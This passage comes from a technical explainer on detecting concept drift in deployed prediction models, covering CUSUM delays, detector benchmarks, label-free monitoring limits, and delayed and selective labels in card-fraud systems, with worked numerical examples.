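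Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay in detecting drift. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the CUSUM threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. In the example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 285 cases to the delay.

### Rare errors and small groups

Small changes take many cases to detect, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the change in the error rate. The table holds the false alarm rate at one per 100,000 cases.

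| Change | Error rate | D per case | ln γ / D | CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases affected | 5% to 8% | 0.0081 | 1,425 | about 690 |
| Errors ten times rarer | 0.5% to 0.8% | 0.00076 | 15,100 | about 4,300 |
| One case in ten affected | 5% to 5.3% | 0.000093 | 124,000 | about 17,400 |

The simple formula clearly fails in the last row, because it predicts a longer delay than you would get from an alarm that went off every 100,000 cases regardless of the data. But even the best test takes 25 times as long as it does when the change affects everyone. If the operator knows the ten groups in advance and runs a separate CUSUM on each, with the same total number of false alarms, the delay falls to about 6,900 cases. This doesn't help detect a change in a group that nobody defined.

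*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) also found, in tests on artificial streams, that drift was harder to detect when it affected only part of one class than when it affected the whole class. ADWIN detected 22% of the partial changes, with an average delay of 2,728 cases, and 39% of the whole-class changes, with an average delay of 1,909 cases. Page-Hinkley detected 64% of the partial changes and 76% of the whole-class changes.

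The overall error rate can also be slow to reveal drift. The bank that flags all 2,000 of its daily online payments makes 1,968 errors a day, nearly all of them false flags, before the thieves move to shops, and 2,032 afterwards. Its error rate rises only from 19.7% to 20.3%, although it now misses 40 of the 48 daily frauds instead of 8. A CUSUM on all errors would need about 14,500 payments to detect this change. A CUSUM that tracks only the share of frauds missed would need about six frauds, or about 1,200 payments. Both figures assume that the bank learns of every fraud immediately.

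Richer signals can shorten the wait further. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses CUSUM to find the point in a text where a language model starts making things up. Its 33 measurements supply an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of one), over 400 times as much as a labelled case in the 5% to 8% example. That estimate depends on a simplified statistical model that treats the measurements as unrelated to one another.

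### Tests that remain valid at every check

An ordinary significance test controls the chance of a false alarm at one planned check. A bank that tests each day's errors at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed. Repeatedly checking a growing set of data also makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another opportunity for one.

An anytime-valid test avoids this, and is usually built from bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every case that the error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. Each error multiplies the money by 1.6, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.968. If the rate is still 5%, the bets are fair, so the expected amount stays at one unit. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%, even if an operator checks after every case and stops at any time.

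The gambler is slow to detect drift that arrives late. During 10,000 stable cases it typically loses almost everything, and it would then need about 9,200 cases at 8% to recover and reach 100. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting its score to zero whenever it would fall below zero, which amounts to starting a new bet. Because it can restart indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator can control only how long that takes on average.

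*What Changed?* (2026) tested a betting method on streams with and without drift. The method raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift. The paper recommends a restarted version to deal with the accumulated losses. The tests used a few artificial streams with ten random runs each, so the 20% figure may not hold for real streams.

An operator could also limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period, such as a model's planned life. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the period's length. Extending the period from one year to ten therefore lengthens the delay by much less than a factor of ten.

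### How detectors compare

In practice, detectors do much worse than these limits suggest. Aguiar and Cano ran nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams, each with one known change, and also on streams with no change. Recall is the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | False alarms per stable stream | Recall | Precision | Delay when detected |
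|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 2.7 | 5% | 1.8% | 2,168 cases |
| ADWIN | 3.8 | 35% | 7.4% | 2,192 cases |
| Page-Hinkley | 12.5 | 72% | 5.2% | 1,867 cases |
| EDDM | 62,914 | 95% | below 0.01% | 15 cases |

EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors, detects nearly every change because it raises alarms nearly all the time. DDM raises few alarms but misses 95% of changes. ADWIN has the best precision of the nine detectors, yet more than 90% of its alarms are false.

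These rankings depend heavily on the model whose errors the detector monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on one stream with gradual drift. Its false alarms were about 238,000 cases apart with a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probability model), but about 1,400 apart with a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. DDM beat CUSUM and ADWIN with naive Bayes and came last with the tree, on a score that combines delay, misses and false alarms.

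Iovine and colleagues then isolated the effect of the detector by giving ten detectors the errors of the same simple classifier, which predicts the most common label among similar recent cases. Across 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. All ran at their default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

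Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes added, and tuned the settings on datasets other than the one used for each test. Tuning improved detection significantly, and SEED, STEPD and ABCD performed best. STEPD had been among the worst in Aguiar and Cano's tests at default settings, with over 4,600 false alarms per stable stream, so poor results without tuning are weak evidence of what a detector can do. However, Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already contained. Shuffling also removes seasonal patterns and runs of related cases, which cause false alarms in real use.

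*What Changed?* made the comparison stricter by adjusting each detector until it raised no false alarms on stable streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in one group of streams, where ADWIN missed 60%. All the error-based detectors that raised no false alarms on stable streams still raised alarms under purely virtual drift. The paper's own detector performed best, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

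Researchers usually judge detectors by delay and false alarms, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) argues that this ignores how useful the response is. Khan and Sadaoui come closer to measuring usefulness by retraining the model on recent cases after each alarm and then measuring how well it separated the two classes. Among DDM-type detectors, EDDM and EWMA gave the most reliable results overall, although Aguiar and Cano had found that both raise very many false alarms. The two studies used different streams, but their results are compatible. If retraining takes little compute and recent cases are plentiful, a false alarm does little harm, while a missed change leaves the model wrong until the next alarm.

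A model that sets off fewer drift alarms can still make worse predictions. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test on network intrusions in which a model trained to resist attacks set off two drift alarms and an ordinary version set off three. The ordinary version's accuracy was nevertheless higher and steadier.

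## Detecting drift without labels

Tests that count a model's errors can't begin until labels arrive, and labels can be expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimate the cost of labeling tweets to detect hate speech on Twitter. At 500 million tweets a day, paying crowd workers to label 0.5% would cost about $50,000 a day. A label-free detector uses only the inputs and the model's own output, which are available at the moment of prediction.

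### Comparing old and new inputs

The simplest label-free detectors are two-sample tests, which compare a window of recent cases with a reference window of older ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single numerical input, such as the amount of a payment. For every possible amount, it computes the share of payments below that amount in each window, and then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With m cases in one window and n in the other, it reports a change at the 5% significance level if the gap exceeds

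1.36 × √((m + n) / (mn))

For two windows of 10,000 payments each, the threshold is 0.019, so the test would detect a rise from 40% to 42% in the share of payments under $20.

Most models have many inputs, and operators often test each one separately. If a model has 52 unrelated inputs and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Separate tests can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose that half of all payments are online and half happen at night, with no connection between the two. If all the online payments later happen at night and all the others by day, each share is still half, so neither test detects the change. Yu and colleagues, who use separate tests in one of their methods, argue that a change in the inputs would probably alter at least one of them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*,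 consider the failure to detect changes in correlation a flaw that can hide drift.

Testing all inputs together avoids this flaw. One way to do this is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and to report drift if it does better than chance. A theorem in the earlier survey by Hinder and colleagues justifies this approach by showing that a distribution drifts exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent.

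The reference window can stay fixed or slide forward with the stream. A sliding reference adapts to changes the operator has already accepted, but it detects slow wear poorly because neighbouring windows hardly differ. A fixed reference will eventually reveal slow wear, along with every other change since the window was recorded.

### Watching the model's output

Input tests react to every input, including those the model ignores. Some detectors therefore compare old and new distributions of the model's scores, such as its estimated probabilities of fraud. According to Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts scores into bands and adds up, over all bands,

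(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Firms typically treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift, but this threshold is coarse. If there are two bands and the high-risk one grows from 10% to 20% of payments, the bank has twice as many alerts, but the index is only 0.08.

Confidence-based performance estimation goes further and treats the model's scores as true probabilities. If the model approves 1,000 payments with an estimated fraud risk of 2% each, the method estimates that about 20 frauds were missed. Solozobov objects that this works only while a score of 2% still means a 2% chance of fraud. Real drift changes the chance of fraud at a given score, so the estimate is least reliable when the operator most needs it.

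Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, train a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. They then run both models and feed the disagreements between them into an ordinary error-based detector such as Page-Hinkley. The detector needs no labels because the student's errors are measured against the teacher's predictions rather than the true labels. The method relies on the hypothesis that drift disrupts the agreement between the models. This is plausible if drift brings unfamiliar inputs, since the student learned to imitate the teacher only on familiar ones.

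### Margin density

Sethi and Kantardzic's method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), tracks how many cases fall near the model's decision boundary. A linear support vector machine, for example, computes w·x + b for each case and classifies the case by the sign of the result. Cases with a value between −1 and 1 lie in the margin, where the classification is uncertain. For models without such a margin, MD3 trains a set of decision trees on different random selections of the inputs. A case counts as uncertain if the trees' average probability for the more likely class is 75% or less.

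MD3 tracks the margin density, the share of cases in the margin, with the same kind of fading average that prequential scores use for errors. The operator chooses a chunk size N, and the fading factor is (N − 1)/N, so the average has a memory of roughly N cases. MD3 flags possible drift when the density moves more than a set number of standard deviations, usually two, from its level in the training data. If N is 500, the normal density is 10% and the standard deviation is 2%, the alarm limits are 6% and 14%. If the true density then jumps to 20%, the estimate passes 14% after about 255 cases, ignoring random variation.

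This reasoning assumes that the model spreads its weight over many inputs. If spammers change only some features of their messages, the changed features suggest a genuine message while the rest still suggest spam, so the message falls in the model's uncertain region. This conflict does not arise in a model that relies on a handful of inputs. When Sethi and Kantardzic tested such a model on a stream of phishing websites, MD3 signalled no drift, and accuracy was no better than with a model that was never updated.

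Researchers moved artificial data in different directions and compared three measures of the change. The Hellinger distance measures how much two input distributions differ, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the inputs moved | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Towards the boundary | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
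| All inputs at once, clear of the margin | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The Hellinger distance is the same for the harmless and harmful shifts in the top two rows, but margin density differs. In the bottom row, the model's error rate rises by half while margin density barely changes. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic changes rare in practice and leave them to specialised methods. That is less reassuring against an adversary, who can look for attacks that stay outside the margin. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that MD3 ignores how attackers behave and that attackers may evade or mislead it.

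### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a reversal

Suppose half of a bank's payments are online and half are in shops, and the bank's model flags every online payment. The table describes two possible worlds.

| Type of payment | Share of payments, both worlds | Fraudulent in World A | Fraudulent in World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| In shops | 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

P(X) is the same in both worlds, and P(Y|X) is reversed. The model catches 95% of frauds in World A and 5% in World B.

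Any label-free detector is a rule that turns a sequence of inputs into an alarm or silence. Let A(x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that it raises an alarm after seeing the inputs x₁ to xₙ. Over all possible sequences,

P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ) × A(x₁, …, xₙ)

This formula does not contain P(Y|X). Both worlds produce any given sequence of inputs with the same probability, so the chance of an alarm is the same in both. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm in World A also has a 1% chance of an alarm in World B, however long it runs.

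A fixed model's scores, confidence, margin density and agreement with a student model depend only on the inputs, so monitoring them does not help detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the inputs unchanged. Sethi and Kantardzic present margin density as a substitute for tracking P(Y|X), but it can serve as one only when the change in P(Y|X) also shifts the inputs. Every label-free method needs some assumption of this kind.

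| Method | What it monitors | What it assumes about harmful drift |
|---|---|---|
| Input tests | Distribution of the inputs | A change in outcomes comes with a change in inputs |
| Score tests | Distribution of the model's scores | The change in inputs also moves the scores |
| Confidence-based estimates | Average estimated risk | P(Y\|X) stays the same, so each score keeps its meaning |
| Student and teacher | Agreement between two models | The change brings inputs on which imitation gets better or worse |
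| MD3 | Share of cases in the margin | The change moves cases into or out of the margin |

These assumptions often hold. For example, when a shop opens a new sales channel, both the mix of payments and the risk of each kind are likely to change. But an operator can't check the assumptions from the inputs, and fraudsters try to break them by copying the payment habits of genuine customers.

### A fraud dashboard that could not react

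Solozobov tested this limit on a public dataset of 590,540 online card transactions covering 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and left it unchanged. Over the next five 30-day windows, a monitoring system tracked the model's inputs, scores and confidence, and combined them into one measure of how much an operator could rely on the available evidence.

In one scenario, a growing share of the frauds was relabelled as legitimate, while every input stayed the same. The observed fraud rate fell from 3.6% in the first of the five windows to 0.2% in the last. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.162 to 0.008. The monitoring score was the same as with the original labels in all five windows.

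The design guaranteed this result, because a fixed model gives identical inputs identical scores and confidence. The result would have been the same if Solozobov had relabelled genuine payments as frauds. The experiment also imitates evasion only loosely. Fraudsters who evade a model move fraud to payments that the model passes, whereas relabelling frauds as genuine makes fraud rarer. If the relabelled frauds were chosen at random, the model still caught about the same share of the remaining frauds, and its F1 score fell because more of its flags were wrong.

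The experiment is still a useful warning about monitoring dashboards. Its measures of inputs, scores and confidence were all computed from the same inputs, so three panels showing them would not be independent checks and would all miss the same drift. A combined score can also mislead. Solozobov's includes the age and completeness of the labels, and it fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows with or without the relabelling. In the last two windows it was low enough for the evidence to be rated "insufficient". An operator might conclude that the dashboard had detected the drift, when the score had fallen only because the labels were getting old.

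The system used only three of the seven kinds of indicator that Solozobov proposes. He expects one of the others, disagreement between several models, to give moderate coverage of real drift. Fixed models can't provide that coverage in this scenario, because their disagreement also depends only on the inputs. A model trained on newer labels could reveal the change, but detection would then depend on labels. Solozobov concludes that operators must check true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest period of undetected error they can accept.

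### Drift that cancels out within a window

A detector can also miss changes that are visible in its data. Most detectors compare the average distribution in one window with the average in another. Hinder and colleagues prove that such a detector misses drift if and only if, for every pair of windows it compares, each kind of case is equally common on average in both. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect measure of distance, so a larger sample or a better statistical test can't remove the problem.

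Suppose a detector compares the past seven days with the seven days before, and 30% of payments are online on weekdays and 60% at weekends. Any seven consecutive days contain five weekdays and two weekend days, so the average daily share is always 38.6% and the detector never reacts. For two sliding windows of equal length, the undetectable changes are those that repeat with a period of one window. With a fixed reference window, drift is undetectable if it repeats in this way after the reference period and has the same average as the reference. When a detector processes separate chunks of data, changes within a chunk can cancel out and go undetected.

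Hinder and colleagues built such streams and ran each setup 500 times, with 1,000 cases per stream and a sliding window of 100. When the test compared two sliding windows, the smallest p-value in a periodic stream was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm. With a fixed reference window of 150 cases, the test detected drift in the same stream in all or nearly all runs. They note that these hidden patterns may be fragile in practice. An opponent would have to know the window length and keep to the pattern, and starting the pattern could itself trigger an alarm.

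Combining detectors helps because drift goes undetected only if every detector misses it. If one detector compares average values over seven-day windows and another over five-day windows, both will miss a pattern only if it repeats every seven days and every five days, which means it repeats daily. Detectors that look for any change within a single window, instead of comparing the averages of two, don't have this weakness.

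Operators can also use the blind spot to ignore changes they expect. Pressure in a water network varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, and a leak changes it further. Hinder and colleagues found that a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows reacted mainly to the leak.

### Changes that do no harm

Many input changes don't make predictions worse, but a drift test can still raise an alarm. Large samples make this problem worse because the test then detects differences too small to matter. With a million payments in each window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold falls from 0.019 to 0.0019, so a shift of 0.2 percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm.

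Sethi and Kantardzic measured these needless alarms by scrambling the quarter of the input features that carried the least information about the label. In six datasets, this changed the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. A detector based on Hellinger distance still raised 12 alarms across the six, while MD3 raised none. When they scrambled the most informative quarter instead, both methods detected the change in every dataset.

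Solozobov's experiment contains a similar case, although he counts it as a success. In another scenario, he added random noise to three inputs, and the monitoring system detected the change in all five windows. In the first window, the noise was mild and the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without it. The system had correctly detected a change in the inputs, but performance had not dropped. By the last window, the noise was much stronger, and F1 had fallen to 0.123 from 0.142.

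A false alarm wastes effort if someone must collect labels to check it, and it makes staff less likely to believe the next one. Sethi and Kantardzic add that in security, an opponent can exploit an overly sensitive detector by triggering alarms until the defender has spent heavily on labels.

### Buying a few labels

Some methods use a label-free test to decide when to request labels. After an alarm, MD3 requests labels for the next N cases and checks whether accuracy has fallen. If it has, the operator retrains the model on those labels. On four security datasets covering spam, phishing and network intrusions, MD3 needed labels for 5.3% to 18.9% of the stream, while the Hellinger detector needed them for 15.8% to 21.9%. MD3 was on average about one percentage point less accurate than a detector that used every label. For their later design, which anticipates attacks, Sethi and Kantardzic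 report needing labels for less than 6% of the stream on average in simulated attacks.

Yu and colleagues request 2N labels, half from before the suspected change and half from after, and use a second test to confirm or reject the alarm. They point out that the second test can remove false alarms but can't detect a change that the first test missed. In World B, nothing in particular would trigger a label request from either their method or MD3.

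To detect pure real drift, the operator has to get labels for some cases even when nothing looks wrong. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a study by Concordia University and the telecoms company Ericsson, presents a method for this called CDSeer. It sorts the latest 1,000 cases into clusters, an expert labels one case from each, and CDSeer spreads these labels to similar cases. It then trains an "inspector" model on the result and applies the Page-Hinkley test to the disagreements between the inspector and the deployed model.

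CDSeer's developers tested it on Ericsson router data in which equipment upgrades had twice changed the relation between network measurements and congestion. They report that the inputs did not drift. CDSeer found both changes using labels for 0.6% of the cases, or about 280, and 71% of its alarms were correct. Page-Hinkley, using every label, found only one change but raised no false alarms. On an artificial stream whose labelling rule reverses partway through, CDSeer found 80% of the changes, and about half of its alarms were correct. An earlier method, ECHO, needed from 0.03% to 100% of the labels depending on the dataset, which makes the labelling effort hard to plan. CDSeer's 0.6% covers only detection, and retraining after an alarm takes more labels.

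CDSeer assumes that cases in the same cluster usually have the same label. This assumption suits routers better than fraud, because a careful thief's payments resemble genuine ones and would fall into the same clusters. A bank could instead check payments at random. In the earlier example, thieves moved to physical shops and the share of fraudulent shop payments rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. A random check of 2,000 shop payments would find about two frauds before the move and ten after it. At 100 checks a day, investigators would need 20 days, and nearly all the payments they checked would be genuine.

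A team can pay for a label only if the outcome has already occurred and someone can establish what it was. An investigator can call a customer about yesterday's payment, but nobody can find out today whether a pump will fail in March or a patient will return to hospital next week.

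## Late and missing labels in payment fraud

When a fraud model scores a payment, the payment is already either fraudulent or genuine, but the bank may not learn which for weeks. If the bank declines the payment, it may never find out.

### From payment to label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a payment moves through a system like the one their industrial partner uses. Suppose a thief tries to buy a phone online with stolen card details. The system first spends a few milliseconds checking things such as the card's status, balance and spending limit. It then applies blocking rules, which investigators write by hand to refuse clearly fraudulent payments. If the payment passes both stages, the bank authorises it and the thief gets the phone.

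In this system, the predictive model receives the payment only after authorisation. It estimates the probability of fraud from the payment's details and facts about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase. The riskiest payments become alerts, and investigators call the cardholders about a small number of them. If the cardholder denies buying the phone, the investigator labels the payment as fraud and blocks the card. Investigators usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one call can produce several labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call these quick labels "feedback".

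If nobody calls the cardholder, the label depends on whether she disputes the payment. She may notice the phone purchase on her statement three weeks later and dispute it, and the bank's procedures then add more delay. If she never disputes it, the bank eventually labels the payment genuine by default, for example after a month, and the model learns from it as a genuine payment.

Most genuine payments are labelled by default when the waiting period ends, but a fraud label can arrive on the first day. So if a bank trained a model on whatever labels had arrived so far, fraud would look far too common among recent payments.

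Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay between the first fraud on a card and the moment the card was blocked. The system they studied blocked about 1% of compromised cards within an hour and 30% within a day. Blocking a large majority took a week to ten days, which is about the delay most studies assume. These figures describe one system, in 2022 or earlier, and exclude frauds that no one discovered. Comparable figures are hard to find because, as Amekoe and colleagues note, few real datasets record label delays.

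### What more frequent retraining can gain

Suppose labels are complete after seven days and the bank retrains its model every 30 days. The newest fully labelled payments in the model's training data are 7 days old just after an update and 37 days old just before the next one, or 22 days on average. Daily retraining lowers the average to 7.5 days. Hourly retraining lowers it to slightly over 7 days, and no schedule can lower it below 7. A five-day attack therefore ends before the frauds that investigators missed can enter the training data.

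Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' experiments show how little frequent retraining can achieve when labels are late. They used two datasets of online payments by European cardholders, with about 22 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014 and 55 million from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. Each model flagged 100 cards a day for investigators to check, and the table shows how many of those cards were compromised with a 15-day label delay.

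| Model | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, never updated | 20 | 23 |
| Retrained daily on labels 15 days late | 24 | 24 |
| Retrained daily with immediate labels (not possible in practice) | 27 | 31 |

In the longer dataset, daily retraining found only one more compromised card per 100 than no retraining. Both retrained models learned from 15 days of payments, so the gap between them comes mainly from the age of those payments. The data contained recent patterns worth learning, but the labels needed to learn them arrived too late. The one-card gain is uncertain because results varied widely from day to day and successive days shared most of their training data.

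Banks can sometimes act on new evidence before the label arrives. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of compromised cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. They trained a neural network to judge each payment by the transactions before and after it. For example, a first purchase in a foreign country looks less suspicious if all the purchases after it are in the same country. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, the network did better than a similar one that used only earlier transactions. This approach can't stop the first fraud, but it can help investigators choose which cards to check next. The network still needs labels that arrive late for training.

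### Updating after every case or in batches

If labels arrive a week late, learning from each one immediately instead of that night makes little difference to how current the model is. The choice then depends mainly on which method learns better from the same labels.

Amekoe and colleagues compared methods that update after every case, such as the adaptive random forest, with batch methods such as XGBoost. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested the methods on about 6.5 million real bank transfers, fewer than 0.1% of them fraudulent, and on five artificial streams with simulated delays. The batch methods predicted better when labels were late.

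Amekoe and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons, which favoured updating after every case, put batch methods at a disadvantage. Those studies used batches of only 500 or 1,000 cases and did not tune each method's settings to the data. In the bank's transfers, a batch of 1,000 would contain less than one fraud on average. Amekoe and colleagues tuned the settings, and they stress the value of keeping old cases when the predicted event is rare. Because XGBoost and the adaptive random forest also learn in different ways, the result doesn't isolate the effect of update timing. It does show that a bank has little reason to give up a good batch method just to update more often.

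Delayed labels make predictions worse for many kinds of data. According to Prati and de Faria, Parreira and Prati (2026) tested eleven datasets at seven levels of delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. Amekoe and colleagues cite an older test in which a fixed delay of 1,000 cases considerably reduced the performance of the adaptive random forest. How much performance a bank loses will depend on how much fraud changes during the delay.

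### Separate models for quick and late labels

Investigators' feedback arrives on the same day but covers very few payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared two ways to use it. The obvious way is to train one model on all available labels. Their alternative is to train one model only on feedback and another only on late labels, then average the two estimated probabilities of fraud.

In the main test, late labels took seven days to arrive. Each night, the late-label model trained on the eight most recent days of fully labelled payments, and the feedback model trained on the last 15 days of feedback. Both were random forests of 100 decision trees. Each tree used all the frauds in its training data but only a random selection of the genuine payments, to reduce the imbalance between the two. The table again shows the number of compromised cards found per 100 checked.

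| Training data | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and late labels, separate models | 35 | 37 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| All payments of the past week, immediate labels | 25 | 30 |
| Feedback and late labels, pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 |

Training on feedback and late labels together barely improved on training on late labels alone, and a model trained only on feedback did much better than the pooled one. This is partly because the late labels far outnumber the feedback, so the feedback had little influence on the pooled model. The 2014–15 data contain about 185,000 payments a day, so eight days of late labels cover about 1.5 million payments, while the feedback comes from 100 cards a day.

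A variant of the experiment shows the effect of weighting more directly. It combined nine models, one for each of the eight days of late labels and one for feedback. Giving the feedback model half the total weight, instead of weighting all nine equally, raised the number of compromised cards found per 100 from 26 to 39 in 2014–15. Fine-tuning the weight seems unnecessary, since even choosing the best one each day with hindsight hardly improved on an equal split between feedback and late labels.

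Models trained on the two sources also learn different things. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, an earlier paper on the same method, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues point out that feedback covers only payments that already looked suspicious. If half the alerts are correct, half the feedback is fraud, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. A model trained on feedback learns to tell frauds from genuine payments that resemble them, which is what investigators need at the top of their list. But its training data includes few ordinary payments, so it can misjudge them. In 2014–15, it ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the late-label model. Averaging the two models helps because a payment reaches the top of the list only if both rate it as risky.

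The separate models even beat the model that had immediate labels for every payment in the past week, so fresh labels can't fully explain their advantage. The focus on suspicious payments and the longer period the feedback covered probably helped too.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested sudden drift by joining payments from ten pairs of non-consecutive months. After the join, the number of compromised cards found fell by 7.7% with separate models and by 12.5% with late labels alone. All these tests replayed past payments and treated the recorded labels as correct, so they leave out investigators' mistakes and frauds that nobody reported.

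### Payments that never get a label

The experiments assume that every authorised payment eventually gets a label. A declined payment usually gets none, because no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute. If the model decides which payments to decline, this creates the selective labels problem, in which the model removes the labels that would show whether those decisions were right.

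Suppose a bank's model declines 100 of 10,000 payments a day, all of them large gift-card purchases. The police then arrest the gang behind most of the gift-card fraud.

| Per day | Before the arrests | After the arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Payments declined | 100 | 100 |
| Frauds among declined payments (unseen) | 36 | 2 |
| Frauds among the 9,900 approved payments | 12 | 10 |
| Measured error rate, approved payments only | 0.12% | 0.10% |
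| True share of frauds stopped | 75% | 17% |
| Genuine payments declined (unseen) | 64 | 98 |
| Total errors | 76 | 108 |

The model now stops only one in six frauds, and nearly everyone it refuses is an honest customer. Yet it appears to have improved, because the bank sees the same number of declined payments and slightly less fraud among the approved ones.

Retraining doesn't fix this. Once the older data drop out of the training window, no labelled gift-card purchases remain in it, so how the new model treats them depends on how it generalises from other payments. If it keeps declining them, the bank never learns that they have become safe. If it approves them while the gang is still active, 36 more frauds a day get through until their labels arrive. The next model may then learn to decline such purchases, and the cycle can start again.

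Missing labels can distort performance estimates far more than late ones. Prati and de Faria simulated both problems with a score that mainly reflected roughly the last 100 cases. Delaying labels by about 25 cases changed the average estimate of recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, by less than one percentage point. Withholding the labels of 90% of flagged cases lowered the estimate by 43 points.

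### Random audits

The direct remedy is to label a random sample of the payments the model would decline. The bank can approve these payments and wait for disputes, or keep them blocked and ask the cardholders about them.

If the bank in the example approves 10% of the gift-card purchases, it approves 10 a day. A week's sample of 70 payments would contain about 25 frauds before the arrests and only one or two after them. That difference is clear, but with a seven-day delay in labels the bank would need about two weeks to see it. Before the arrests, the bank would let through 3.6 extra frauds a day, along with 6.4 purchases by honest customers. A 1% audit would reduce both the fraud losses and the number of labels to a tenth. Phone calls avoid the fraud losses but take up investigators' time.

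The bank also has to account for the audit's sampling rate when it calculates recall. Before the arrests, the bank's audit finds 3.6 of the 36 frauds that the model flags each day, while all 12 missed frauds eventually show up among the approved payments. A simple count of known frauds gives a recall of 3.6/15.6, or 23%, although the true figure is 75%. Since the bank audits one in ten flagged payments, it should count each audited payment ten times, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. This gives 36/48, or 75%.

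Prati and de Faria tested it on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, using a simulated 10% audit of flagged payments. Over 15 runs with no delay, the simple count understated recall by 43 points on average, while the weighted count was off by half a point. However, the method needs enough frauds to work. When the score gave more weight to recent cases, it effectively relied on fewer than two frauds, and the weighted estimate was 29 points too low on average and varied widely between runs.

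They also tried filling in the missing labels with the model's own estimated probabilities of fraud. After they adjusted these probabilities to match the labels that had arrived, the estimate of recall was 1 point too low when labels arrived without delay and 14 points too low when they were delayed. Without the adjustment, the estimated F1 score in one run was 0.95, while the true score was 0.012. The model gave a high fraud probability to everything it flagged, so nearly all its flags counted as correct. The model was also poor, flagging about a quarter of all payments, so these figures are better evidence of how the estimates can fail than of how large the errors would be at a bank.

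### Correcting the training data

Weighting can also be applied to training, with the aim of making a biased set of labelled cases resemble the whole stream. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on investigators' feedback. If s = 1 means that a payment was selected for feedback, its weight in training is

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

A payment that was half as likely to be selected therefore counts twice as much.

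The correction made the alerts worse. With it, the feedback model found 26 compromised cards per 100 in 2014–15 and 25 in 2013–14, compared with 32 in both periods without it. The riskiest payments are the most likely to be selected, so the formula gives them the lowest weights, and the model learns less from the cases that matter most for choosing alerts. Some of the drop may instead be due to the different type of random forest used in the weighted version.

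The same correction did help when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues selected training cases at random from payments over €500, where selection depended on the amount and not on the model's risk score. No weighting can make up for a kind of payment that never gets a label, because there are no labeled examples of it to weight.

### Active learning

Active learning uses the model's predictions to select which cases to label, usually those with the most uncertain predictions. Labeling a payment with an estimated fraud probability of 50% may be more informative than labeling one at 99%, so a bank might improve its model with fewer checks than a random audit would need.

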